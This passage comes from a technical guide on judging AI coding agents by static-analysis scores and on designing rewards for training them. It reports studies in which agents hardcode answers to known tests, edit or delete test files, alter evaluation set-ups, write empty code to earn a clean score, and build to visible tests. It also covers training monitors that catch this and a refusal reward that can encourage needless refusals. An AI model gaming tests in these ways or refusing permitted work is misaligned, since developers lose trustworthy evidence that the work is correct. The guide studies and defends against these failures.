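GPT-4 was not necessarily gaming the analyser. Bandit and CodeQL check for different flaws, and a model that is given only Bandit's report gets no feedback on what CodeQL would flag. The gains on Bandit could be real improvements that CodeQL doesn't measure. The experiment can't settle this because the researchers didn't test what the programs do, and they acknowledge that a repair may have left a program incorrect.

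Adding a second analyser is still an easy precaution. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) supplements CodeQL with a benchmark that also uses SonarQube, to reduce the risk that its conclusions depend on one tool. A second analyser works only alongside tests, because neither tool would detect a deleted feature.

### The same budget without a loop

Some of a loop's improvement over a single call may also come from the extra attempts, since an agent that revises a program seven times calls the model eight times. Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to use the same number of calls. The model writes n solutions to the task without seeing its earlier ones, and a program scores them and keeps the best.

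Kadam compared ten techniques with best-of-n on four models, at equal budgets of four, eight and sixteen calls. The analyser loop beat best-of-n by more than the statistical uncertainty only on issue counts from its own analysers. A language-model judge rated the loop's code lower on all four models.

On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the loop also lowered one strong model's pass rate by 9.94 points compared with a single attempt, even though it checked revisions against the public tests. This drop may be partly specific to the benchmark. Models have probably seen its problems in training, so a first attempt may be close to a memorised solution that revision can only make worse. On problems from contests held after the models' training ended, Kadam found no detectable change in correctness for any technique.

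Best-of-n is not a neutral comparison, because Kadam's scoring program also used analyser results. Best-of-n showed signs of the same weakness. For both Gemma models in the experiment, drawing more samples lowered the share of hidden tests that the chosen solution passed. This would be expected if having more candidates made the analyser-weighted score more likely to favour solutions that look clean but don't work.

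In a broader comparison on one model, Kadam tested 66 published techniques, including loops, prompting methods and training methods. Fifty-one scored better than a single attempt on the quality they were designed to improve. Only one was clearly better than best-of-n, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse. Many of the gains in the original papers may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to the method.

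These results come from a single author, so another group should repeat them before anyone relies on the exact figures. Language models did much of the accompanying literature review, including selecting studies and extracting data. A second person who rechecked a sample agreed with 80% of the decisions made on full papers. This weakens the review more than the experiment, which measured the techniques directly. The judge's ratings are the least reliable part of the experiment because such ratings have matched human opinions of readability poorly.

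Analyser loops do better when they reject revisions that fail tests. Kadam describes an experiment by Blyth and colleagues in which GPT-4o received a few Bandit and Pylint findings in each round, and the loop kept a revision only if it passed the tests and did not worsen the overall score. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with Bandit warnings fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. The experiment shows that an analyser loop can reduce warnings without sacrificing correctness, though the model also had many more attempts over ten rounds than in the single call it started from.

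Best-of-n suits new code better than existing code. A team with a thousand warnings in a working system can't have a model rewrite the whole system eight times, but it can sample several fixes for each warning, as CORE did, and discard those that fail the build or the tests before a developer chooses among the rest.

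## Training a model on a quality score, with tests as the guard

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model, whereas choosing the best of eight attempts leaves the model unchanged for the next task. Developers give each attempt a number, called the reward, and adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-reward attempts more likely.

### From a score to a reward

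Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, a recipe for training models to write secure code, describe a typical training step. The model receives a batch of prompts and writes several responses to each one. Automatic checkers, such as tests and a security analyser, grade the responses. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each response with the others for the same prompt:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group
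```

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only reward differences within the group matter, so if every response gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

If one response in a hundred gets a high score through a trick, and each round of training doubles the odds of that trick, the model will use it in 56% of responses after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Real training is less regular, but a trick tends to spread as long as it scores above the group's average. Once nearly every response uses it, the rewards hardly differ, so further training does little to discourage it. By contrast, finding the trick in one guided run doesn't make it more likely in the next.

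### REAL and the empty program

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only when an analyser found no defects in its code. The model learned to write empty code or comments. An empty file also gets full marks on the Maintainability Index, but in these experiments the reward changed what the model wrote next.

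The researchers responded by adding tests to the reward. Their system, REAL, uses this formula:

```
reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × tests
```

The quality score is 1 if the analyser finds no issues and 0 otherwise. The test score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Code that fails to run gets −1 instead.

The analyser for maintainability is MyPy, a type checker for Python. It reports problems such as mismatched types and functions that don't declare a return type. It covers only a small part of maintainability, since a tangled 300-line function can pass if its types are correct.

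Yao and colleagues then trained models of three sizes with each half of the reward alone and with both together. The table shows the results on 519 programming problems, as percentages of the programs. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (weights).

| Size | Reward | Passed all tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Before training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
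| 0.5 | Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | Quality and tests | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
| 3 | Before training | 49.9 | 14.1 | 9.8 |
| 3 | Quality only | 46.6 | 93.8 | 44.3 |
| 3 | Tests only | 56.1 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| 3 | Quality and tests | 55.5 | 92.7 | 52.4 |
| 7 | Before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| 7 | Quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| 7 | Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| 7 | Quality and tests | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

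With the quality reward alone, the smallest model wrote almost perfectly clean code that hardly ever worked. The largest lost only 2.5 points on the tests, probably because a more capable model soon learns to write real programs that satisfy MyPy, and an empty program then gets no higher reward. Rewarding quality alone is therefore risky, but it doesn't always stop the model from writing useful code.

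On 85 database tasks, rewarding tests alone raised the largest model's pass rate from 65% to 87% but cut the share of programs without a security finding from 88% to 6%. With the combined reward, 86% of programs passed the tests and none had a security finding.

The analyser that supplied the reward also measured the quality of the results, as in the CodeHealth experiment. Much of the gain on MyPy may just be added type declarations. Evidence from independent measures is scarce. Kadam found no well-documented study that rewarded a model using a learned judge of readability and maintainability, then checked those qualities with independent measures.

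### PurpCode's payment for refusing

Liu and colleagues had the same problem with security. Their rewards were all or nothing at first, and models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure.'" They changed the rule for secure coding tasks so that a response earns the full reward only if it contains code and the analyser, Amazon's CodeGuru, finds nothing serious in it. A refusal without code earns 0.8, because a model should refuse malicious requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

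The 0.8 reward for refusing gives the model an incentive to refuse even harmless requests. Code earns 1 if it is secure and 0 if it isn't, so writing it has a higher expected reward only when the chance of success exceeds 80%. Liu and colleagues counter this by mixing in ordinary coding problems, which they grade with tests, and basic security questions on which refusals earn nothing. They report that unnecessary refusals became less common.

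The new rule also doesn't require secure code to do what the user asked. A trivial program contains code and has no vulnerabilities, so it would earn the full reward on these tasks. Any incentive against writing such programs has to come from the other tasks in the mix.

### Averaging against multiplying

Even when the reward includes tests, an empty program can get a higher reward than an honest attempt. Suppose a training run gives equal weight to a graded quality score and the share of tests passed. An empty program has a quality of 1 and passes no tests, so it gets a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50. An honest attempt at a hard task has a quality of 0.6 and passes 30% of the tests, so it gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

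Even a gap of 0.05 matters because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group. In a group with one empty program and three such honest attempts, the empty program has an advantage of 1.73 and each honest attempt has −0.58. Multiplying the quality score by the test score gives 0 for the empty program and 0.18 for each honest attempt, which reverses the signs of the advantages without changing their size.

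Lowering the weight on quality also works in this example, but only below 0.43. If the honest attempt passed 10% of the tests instead of 30%, the weight would have to be below 0.20. A weight that is low enough for easy tasks may therefore be too high for hard ones.

REAL trained its models on a weighted sum of quality and test rewards, and they still didn't collapse. The quality reward is all or nothing, so at equal weights an empty program earns 0.50, while a clean program that passes even one test earns more. Empty programs are therefore a better option only while the model has difficulty writing clean code. For REAL's models this phase was probably short, since the quality reward levelled off before the test reward did. In one example, the model first learned to build a database query safely and only later learned to retrieve the right records.

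Multiplying has a weakness too. The table compares it with averaging and with a third rule, which rewards the share of tests passed and adds the quality score only if the program passes them all.

| Program | Quality | Tests | Average | Product | Quality after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Tidy but mostly wrong | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
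| Correct but untidy | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Averaging doesn't separate the last two programs, and multiplying gives the mostly wrong one a higher score. Only the third rule scores the correct program clearly higher. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers. They warn against weighted sums that let a proxy make up for failed tests, and recommend using test results to decide whether the proxy counts at all. Fixed weighted sums were still common in the work they reviewed.

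### When almost nothing passes

Multiplication hinders learning most on hard tasks. Suppose only 2% of attempts pass any test, and the model writes eight attempts per prompt. In 85% of groups, all eight will fail every test, so every product will be zero and the model will learn nothing from the group. The third rule has the same problem. Averaging still gives the attempts different scores, but these differences only teach the model to write tidier code that doesn't work.

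Developers can look for prompts that do produce differences. Liu and colleagues measure what fraction of the last batch did so and enlarge the next batch to compensate. Developers can also give partial credit. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives some reward to a program that has valid syntax, runs or prints something, even if its output is wrong. A weak model can learn from these partial rewards, but a program can also earn them by printing anything at all. The overall reward is a weighted sum of function and security. The security part remains largely untested, because the analyser reported no findings in the paper's small evaluation.

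Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained two diffusion models using a Pylint score as the reward in place of test results. Diffusion models write a program by repeatedly refining a masked draft instead of adding one word at a time. For DiffuCoder, the test reward stayed near zero throughout training, even with ten attempts per prompt. Rewarding the Pylint score instead raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 67.1% on HumanEval's short problems and from 14.9% to 15.5% on the harder LiveCodeBench. Dream-Coder gained less than two points on HumanEval and almost nothing on LiveCodeBench.

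Rewarding a quality score alone made a model's code more correct, which seems to contradict the early REAL experiments. But the researchers ran Pylint only on code they could extract and parse, so an empty answer earned nothing. Pylint also reports errors such as undefined names, which often make tests fail. The score may also have contributed less than it appears, because a reward that checked only whether the answer contained any code brought DiffuCoder to 65.2% on HumanEval, nearly as high as Pylint did. On LiveCodeBench, that simpler reward brought Dream-Coder to 8.1%, twice its result with Pylint.

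Other researchers have made quality rewards more precise. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trace each finding from the linter Ruff to the words that caused it, so the penalty falls on the faulty line instead of the whole program. Their reward is a weighted sum that also covers syntax and tests. Training with it raised a small model's accuracy on a set of basic Python problems from 46.0% to 65.3%. They didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so the linter's contribution is unknown.

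They also list a bias related to code length among the unsolved problems. Kadam cites a 2026 study by Skopin and Kotelnikov in which penalties from static analysis alone pushed small models towards shorter programs, a milder version of writing no code.

Quality scores can also do harm when developers use them to prepare training examples. Kadam describes LPO, a method whose developers had a model repeatedly refine code for security. This produced "overengineered and low quality code", and training on it made models less useful for coding.

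### Gaming the visible tests

All these designs rely on tests to stop the model from gaming the quality score. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a coding model, describes a strict version. A run earns the full score only if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Failed runs earn partial credit for the tests they pass. According to the report, this prevents reward hacking such as producing invalid code or weakening the tests. It can do so only if the agent can neither influence the tests nor pass them without solving the task.

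In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often agents take such routes. They gave agents ten minutes for each of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The agent could read and edit the files containing the problem, a template for the solution, some of the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

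The table shows what three commercial agents did on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex ran on GPT-5, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect solution | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Answers to known tests written into the program | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
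| Test files changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Shortcut that works for only some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Test files deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Gabor and colleagues count storing answers and changing test files as reward hacking. They classify shortcuts separately, as undesirable behaviour, because a shortcut may be an honest best effort. Gemini deleted test files only after its solution had passed, apparently to clean up.

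Outright hacking was rare on these problems. On the other nine, where the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers, Codex stored answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Nine problems are too few for reliable rates, but the pattern makes sense because an agent may be unable to pass a faulty test without cheating. In training, such a test would reward the hack and penalise the correct solution.

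The researchers also ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on the same harness. They found no significant trend in hacking over time across all developers, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that stronger models may be hacking on harder problems instead.

### How well the detectors worked

On the 145 sound problems, the withheld tests failed every solution with stored answers. But three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, visible and withheld, because the tests didn't cover enough cases. The withheld tests also failed some honest solutions that were too slow or had missed an unusual input.

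Checking for edited test files caught only Gemini, whose solutions were correct anyway.

Language models that read the problem and the finished program did better. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 made no errors, while GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. With the faulty problems included, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 confirmed cases across the Codex and Claude runs. The evidence is thin because there were so few confirmed cases and because people reviewed the runs that a detector had flagged but only a few of the others.

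Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which judges did much worse on repository tasks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces a benchmark with longer sessions, averaging 26 turns, to test detectors under more realistic conditions. If a judge helps set the reward during training, the model may learn to write hacks that the judge misses. EvilGenie didn't test that, because its agents weren't being trained against the judge.

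### A perfect score without the library

A sound, hidden test suite can still miss what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents a working data table written in React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and asked them to rebuild it in Angular, another toolkit, as a library that other programs could reuse. Both agents used GitHub Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

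The Microsoft researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. The agents had no access to them in six runs. In the other 12, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Since a table works only as part of a page, the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library.

Without access to the tests, the agents produced real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161.

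The researchers then checked where each run had put the code for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the 12 runs, the demo contained its own version of at least one feature, and the library's version was unused or missing. This happened in five of GPT-5.5's six runs and two of Claude's. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file and had no library.

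Two runs with perfect scores show why the tests couldn't reveal this. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in a Claude run, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. When they did the same in a GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed, because the demo used its own copy of that code.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, since the tests were genuine and the code behaved correctly. It still fits the broader definition of metric gaming, because the pass count rose far more than the library's usefulness. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they check behaviour and the problem was where the code was placed. The task required it to be in a reusable place, which is a matter of maintainability. Tests that guard a quality reward may therefore miss the property the reward is meant to improve.

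Telling the agents to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal" made some difference. Claude kept all four features in the library in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a looser prompt. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both runs in which it used the tests despite the warning. The study shows that this can happen, but 18 runs on one task are too few to show how common it is.

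### Monitoring the model during training

EvilGenie and Ma's experiment both tested finished models. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, reports what happened during training. The team gave a model issues to fix in real repositories and rewarded it when its patch passed the tests. They then reviewed the model's actions for behaviour that could earn a pass without honest debugging. In total, 60.0% of the runs passed the tests.

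| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history for hints | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the evaluation set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the patch to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

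The first five behaviours were associated with lower pass rates. They may still have helped the model, which may have used them mainly when it was stuck. The team had also closed some obvious leaks beforehand, for instance by removing later commits from the project's history. Retrieving an existing solution was rare but was associated with a pass rate 12 points above average, so training would tend to encourage it.

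The team then added a monitor that examined every command, file access and network request, and penalised suspicious ones. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table shows the average results on three benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
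| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The totals are the sum of the first two rows. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although over 40% of its passes involved flagged behaviour. The training curves show that late in the unmonitored run, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

The true violation rate is probably higher than 0.6%, because the same monitor that penalised the model also counted the violations. A model trained this way may have learned to avoid only the violations the monitor recognises, which is why the team keeps updating the list.

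The team saw a different kind of gaming when it trained models to build web pages. When a judge scored the source code and screenshots, the models wrote longer and longer code. The length stayed stable when the team switched to a judge that clicked through the page and scored what happened. In the study by Skopin and Kotelnikov, static-analysis penalties led to shorter code, so whether gaming lengthens or shortens code depends on the measure.

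The team also filtered out training tasks with vague instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. This improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Filtering may also reduce hacking, since agents hacked the tests far more often on EvilGenie's nine faulty problems.

### What developers publish about training

The direct evidence on quality rewards comes mostly from small research models. REAL's models had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote short, self-contained programs, and the model that Jolfaei and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion. PurpCode's model is the largest, at 32 billion, but its quality reward concerned security. The collapse in REAL's comparison was worst in the smallest model, so these results are a poor guide to how a much larger model would respond.

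Commercial developers publish much less. The KAT-Coder and Qwen reports describe how their developers reward coding work, but both reports are the developers' own accounts of internal training runs. Gabor and colleagues note that Anthropic has published reward-hacking rates for its Claude 4 and 4.5 models without releasing the tasks or explaining its classifiers in much detail. OpenAI has reported reward hacking by an early training version of one of its reasoning models.

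None of this shows whether the agents in EvilGenie or *Building to the Test* were trained on a maintainability score, so their behaviour can't be used as evidence about such training. Ma and colleagues leave open whether their agents build to the test because of post-training or because of something more basic in the models.

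## Checking that the code improved and not only the score

Once an agent has worked to raise a score, the score is weak evidence that the code improved, and so are any tests the agent could run. A team needs other evidence, some of which it can collect only if it prepares before the run.

### Before the run

The team first records a baseline: the commit, the score, the full list of findings, the existing suppressions, the number of decision points and the test results. Without the old list of findings, nobody can tell later whether one smell has replaced another. A script can collect all of this in minutes. The team should use the same tool versions before and after the run, since an analyser update can change the score even if the code stays the same. The baseline covers only what the tools measure, so it won't show whether vague names have replaced clear ones.

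Next, the team hides some tests and one measure from the agent. The tests should be based on the requirements and preferably written by a person. Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* that tests written in the same workflow as the code may repeat its assumptions instead of checking them. The agent can't use hidden tests to catch its own mistakes, so holding back about a quarter of the tests seems a reasonable compromise.

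Mutation testing helps show whether the tests are strong enough. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as turning `>` into `>=`, and reruns the tests, which ought to fail. In the dashboard project from *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, one file had 100% statement coverage, yet the tests passed after 13 of the tool's changes. The file had no unit tests, and a large test of the whole application had only executed its lines. Mutation testing uses a lot of computing time, so the developer started it by hand instead of running it continuously.

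The withheld measure must not depend on the tools that guided the agent. In Kadam's experiment, SonarQube imported the findings of Pylint and Bandit, so its issue count partly repeated theirs. Kadam gave more weight to measures that none of these tools had computed. Of 29 techniques for writing secure code, 23 produced fewer detector warnings than best-of-n sampling, but only six did better on a benchmark that requires code to work and be secure.

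Finally, the team puts the analyser's configuration, the thresholds and the scripts that run the tests where the agent can't write to them. Instructing the agent not to change them is too weak a safeguard, and so is a filter on file names, which agents bypassed in the experiments of Chapados and colleagues. Isolation by the operating system blocked every attempt on the other two benchmarks. It takes engineering time to set up, and the agent has to ask a person whenever a setting needs to change. Read-only settings don't prevent suppression comments, because the agent writes those in the code.

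### After the run

The steps after the run are ordered from quickest to slowest, so that nobody spends an hour reading a change that a script could have rejected. The times are rough estimates for a change of a few hundred lines.

| Step | What it can reveal | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List new suppressions and changed settings | Warnings that the agent hid | Seconds, plus a few minutes to judge each one | Code that avoids a rule without fixing the problem |
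| 2. Compare the total number of decision points | Splits that moved branches without removing any | Seconds | Whether a removed branch was a necessary check |
| 3. Put single-use helpers back and score again | How much of the gain depends on splitting | Minutes, once somebody has written the script | The difference between good and bad splits |
| 4. Compare the full lists of smells | One problem traded for another | Minutes | Problems for which the analyser has no rule |
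| 5. Run the withheld tests and measure | Broken behaviour, or a gain only on the target | Minutes, plus the work of writing the tests | Untested behaviour and, for the tests, poor structure |
| 6. Have a reviewer compare the versions without seeing the score | Whether the names and divisions make sense | Half an hour or more | Small differences, and problems outside the code she reads |

The list in step 1 should include any code that has moved into a folder the analyser skips. For the same reason, the count in step 2 should cover the whole repository, including the tests.

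In step 3, the team should inline the helpers in both versions so that helpers from the old code don't distort the comparison. For cyclomatic complexity, a script can add each single-use helper's decision points to its caller's. A score such as CodeHealth needs real code, so a refactoring tool or a second agent has to produce a scratch copy with the helpers inlined. Inlining undoes good splits as well as bad ones, so a large drop justifies reading the new helpers but not rejecting them.

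The reviewer should get the two versions in random order, without the agent's summary of its work. It is better to ask her where she would make a particular change, such as adding a supplier, and what she would have to read before making it, because asking which version she prefers mostly measures taste.

Even careful reviewers disagree. In Kadam's experiment, two people rated 383 programs without being told which technique or model had produced them, although the style of a program could sometimes reveal the technique. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the combined ratings, no technique differed from best-of-n sampling by more than 0.19 points on a five-point scale, a difference within the margin of error. A single reviewer can recognise a bad split but can't confirm a small average improvement.

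A language model can do a first review of the code. Kadam's judge correlated with Kadam's own ratings at 0.79, far better than the judges in the CoReEval benchmark did with human ratings. Such a review is worth running more than once, since a second run on the dashboard project found an issue that the first had missed. The judge is a useful check only if the agent can't submit code to it repeatedly.

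### A worked decision

This example uses invented figures. An agent was told to raise a billing module's score and clear its linter warnings. The scoring tool ignores the linter's suppression comments, and the original module had no single-use helpers.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Decision points | 212 | 209 |
| Suppressions | 3 | 17 |
| Score after inlining | 6.8 | 7.1 |
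| Withheld tests passed | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

The score rose by 2.3 points, of which 0.3 points, or 13%, survive inlining. The program has only three fewer decision points. Most of the gain therefore depends on splitting, and the reviewer has to judge whether the splits are any good. She goes through the change part by part:

| Part of the change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eight helpers with clear names and few inputs | Accept | A reader can usually skip them |
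| Four helpers that depend on flags from their caller | Reject | A reader has to follow the same logic through several places |
| A table of date formats that replaced two conditions | Accept | Adding a format now takes one line |
| The removal of a check for negative quantities | Reject | It made the withheld test fail |
| Five new suppressions with reasons | Accept | She confirmed each reason in the calling code |
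| Nine new suppressions without reasons | Send back | The agent must fix each problem or justify leaving it |

The team merges nothing until the check is restored and all 60 tests pass. It then repeats the procedure, because the revision may introduce new problems. The final version will probably score less than 9.1, and the team shouldn't ask the agent to recover the lost points, because even the 0.3 points that remained after inlining may have come partly from deleting the check.

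If nobody has time to read the helpers, the team should reject the whole change. The old module worked, and a gain of 0.3 points is little evidence that the new one is better.

### A later change by someone else

The strongest test is to have someone who did not work on the refactoring make a real change to the code. The team records how long the work takes, how many files it touches and what it breaks. To compare the old and new versions, separate groups have to make the same change to each, and each group needs enough people to average out differences in skill.

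Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Echoes of AI*. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI assistants. New developers were then randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and found no significant difference in completion time or code quality. It took place in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, and nobody had optimised the code against a score. Even with 151 people, the results could not rule out a small effect. A single team therefore can't expect a statistically convincing answer, but it can still learn a lot from seeing where one colleague gets stuck.

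An agent can act as the later developer, as in Patel and colleagues' comparison of agent code with human code, and it costs much less than a person. The team should record the agent's effort as well as its success. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) gave agents 33 tasks on six pairs of codebases, one cleaner than the other in each pair. Cleaner code didn't change whether the agents finished, but it reduced by about a third how often they reopened files they had already edited. Whether code that is easier for an agent is also easier for a person is still an open question.

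*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) challenges the need for structural review. In all ten combinations tested, later maintenance went worse when it started from the agent's own earlier changes than when it started from the developers' code. The paper attributes this to inherited test failures. When the earlier tests still passed, the agent's code was as good a starting point as the developers'. It therefore recommends keeping the tests from every earlier task and running them after each change, instead of reviewing agent code for style or structural drift.

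Teams should keep those tests, which take little effort to rerun, but changes still need review. In one of the paper's own cases, an agent fixed only the places that the tests covered, and its change passed two rounds of maintenance before it broke code added later. Patel and colleagues also required the agent's version to pass the existing tests, and still found that it was harder to build on. Neither study asked people to work on the code.

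Version control history is a weak substitute for these experiments. The dashboard's developer usually first notices trouble when small changes start to touch more files, and a script can track the number of files per change without extra work from anyone.

### Comparing methods

A team that wants to choose between prompts, models or kinds of feedback needs a controlled comparison. Chapados and colleagues list eight checks for experiments that intervene during an agent's run:

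| Check | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Give a control group the same instructions on the same schedule, without measurements | Crediting the measurements with the effect of a reminder |
| Judge the results by outcomes that the agent never saw | Rewarding success on the target itself |
| Examine the edits behind the score | Mistaking a split for simpler logic |
| State the scale of the effect and report each model before averaging | Hiding differences between models |
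| Identify which units are independent | Treating related tasks as separate evidence |
| Isolate hidden tests and solutions through the operating system | Letting agents find the answers |
| Account for runs that produced no result | Comparing only the runs that went well |
| Label choices made after seeing the results | Presenting a chance finding as a planned test |

Comparisons within a single company are especially likely to use related tasks. On SWE-EVO, seven of the eight estimates of the models' erosion had intervals that excluded zero when the researchers treated the updates as independent, but only four did when they grouped the updates by project. Testing a method on forty issues from one repository also can't show that it will work on another.

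The reminder-only group is necessary because it's hard to predict whether a reminder will help or harm. Chapados and colleagues found that reminders lowered erosion, most clearly on SlopCodeBench. In Kadam's experiment, a single call with a quality instruction produced 4.0 to 7.1 more maintainability issues per 1,000 lines than a plain request, on all four models. The tasks and measures differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a team can't assume that its own reminder will help. A further group could receive the complexity limit without any measurements, a test that Chapados and colleagues leave for later work.

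The checklist lacks a baseline with equal compute, such as best-of-n sampling with the same number of model calls. The team should keep a single attempt in the comparison, because best-of-n can itself lower correctness. It should also record tokens, since eight short revisions may use far fewer than eight complete solutions.

The team should report results separately for each model and run all the conditions for a model at the same time. In Chapados and colleagues' Commit0 experiment, some of the DeepSeek runs without messages used a different mix of providers on a different date, which makes the effect of the reminder on DeepSeek less certain. Kadam recommends reporting quality both for all outputs and for correct outputs alone, because a program that does almost nothing can look simple or secure.

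### Reporting a measure without gating on it

A gate suits a check with a clear right answer. For example, a team can block any change that breaks an earlier test, suppresses a warning without giving a reason or alters an analyser setting without approval. A gate can also stop code from getting much worse, as curl's complexity limit does.

If the right value of a measure depends on what the code is for, it is better to report the measure to people than to include it in the gate. Average complexity, coverage and the number of imports between files are examples. Leaving such a measure out of the gate also helps keep it informative, just as one money total stayed informative when the Bank of England chose a different one as its main gauge.

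People often ignore reports, as they do analyser warnings, so a report needs an owner and a regular decision that depends on it, such as which module to clean up next month.

Chapados and colleagues' complexity reports blocked nothing, but agents still went back to most of the functions listed. Once an agent has a number and a limit in its context, the number becomes a target. A team that only wants to monitor a measure has to keep the reports out of the agent's context.

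### Several measures or one

In the bell-curve model of a noisy score, when quality and error have equal spreads, half of a file's lead over the mean score is real, on average. Averaging four measures with unrelated errors cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so the real share rises to 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80%. If all four share the same error, for example because they all give short functions higher scores, the share stays at 50%. The model covers only random errors, but an agent can also search for edits that raise all four scores at once.

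Some evidence suggests that adding a second measure helps. In Chapados and colleagues' SlopCodeBench runs, complexity reports cancelled the side effect of coverage reports. In REAL, including tests in the reward kept the smallest model from writing clean code that didn't work. In both cases, the two measures had quite different weaknesses.

More feedback can also make things worse. When given both reports, the SlopCodeBench agents acted on fewer complexity warnings and may have passed slightly fewer tests. The dashboard's developer found that every new set of rules flagged both real and irrelevant issues, and worried that too much feedback would push the agent to over-engineer its refactoring.

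Using several similar measures adds little protection against gaming. Compared with best-of-n sampling, Kadam's analyser loop, which used Pylint, Bandit and Safety, left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, but cognitive complexity was clearly better on only one model and clearly worse on another.

Choosing measures with different blind spots matters more than having many of them. A team should also require the code to meet each measure separately instead of combining them into a weighted sum. Showing the agent one or two measures and withholding the rest gives the team independent evidence without overloading the agent.

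### Choosing which changes to check

This procedure can take more time than the agent saves. For example, an agent might make 100 small clean-up changes a week, each saving a developer 30 minutes. If a full review of each change takes 40 minutes, reviewing them all would take 67 hours to save 50.

Ullrich and colleagues consider it infeasible to review every decision an agent makes. They suggest five criteria for choosing which ones to review: the possible impact, how much of the system the decision affects, how uncertain the evidence is, how hard the decision would be to undo, and how much effort it takes to validate. They also warn that an agent's confidence is no substitute for evidence. Their proposal is untested, and they don't say how to combine the criteria, but a team can turn most of them into a simple rule.

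Steps 1 to 5 run on every change, with scripts doing nearly all the work. A person reviews the change if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It affects payments, security, personal data or anything else that would be hard to undo.
- It edits a file with ten or more callers.
- It adds a suppression, or changes an analyser setting or an existing test.
- It deletes an input check or an error handler.
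- It adds a single-use helper with more than four inputs.
- It makes the withheld measure worse.

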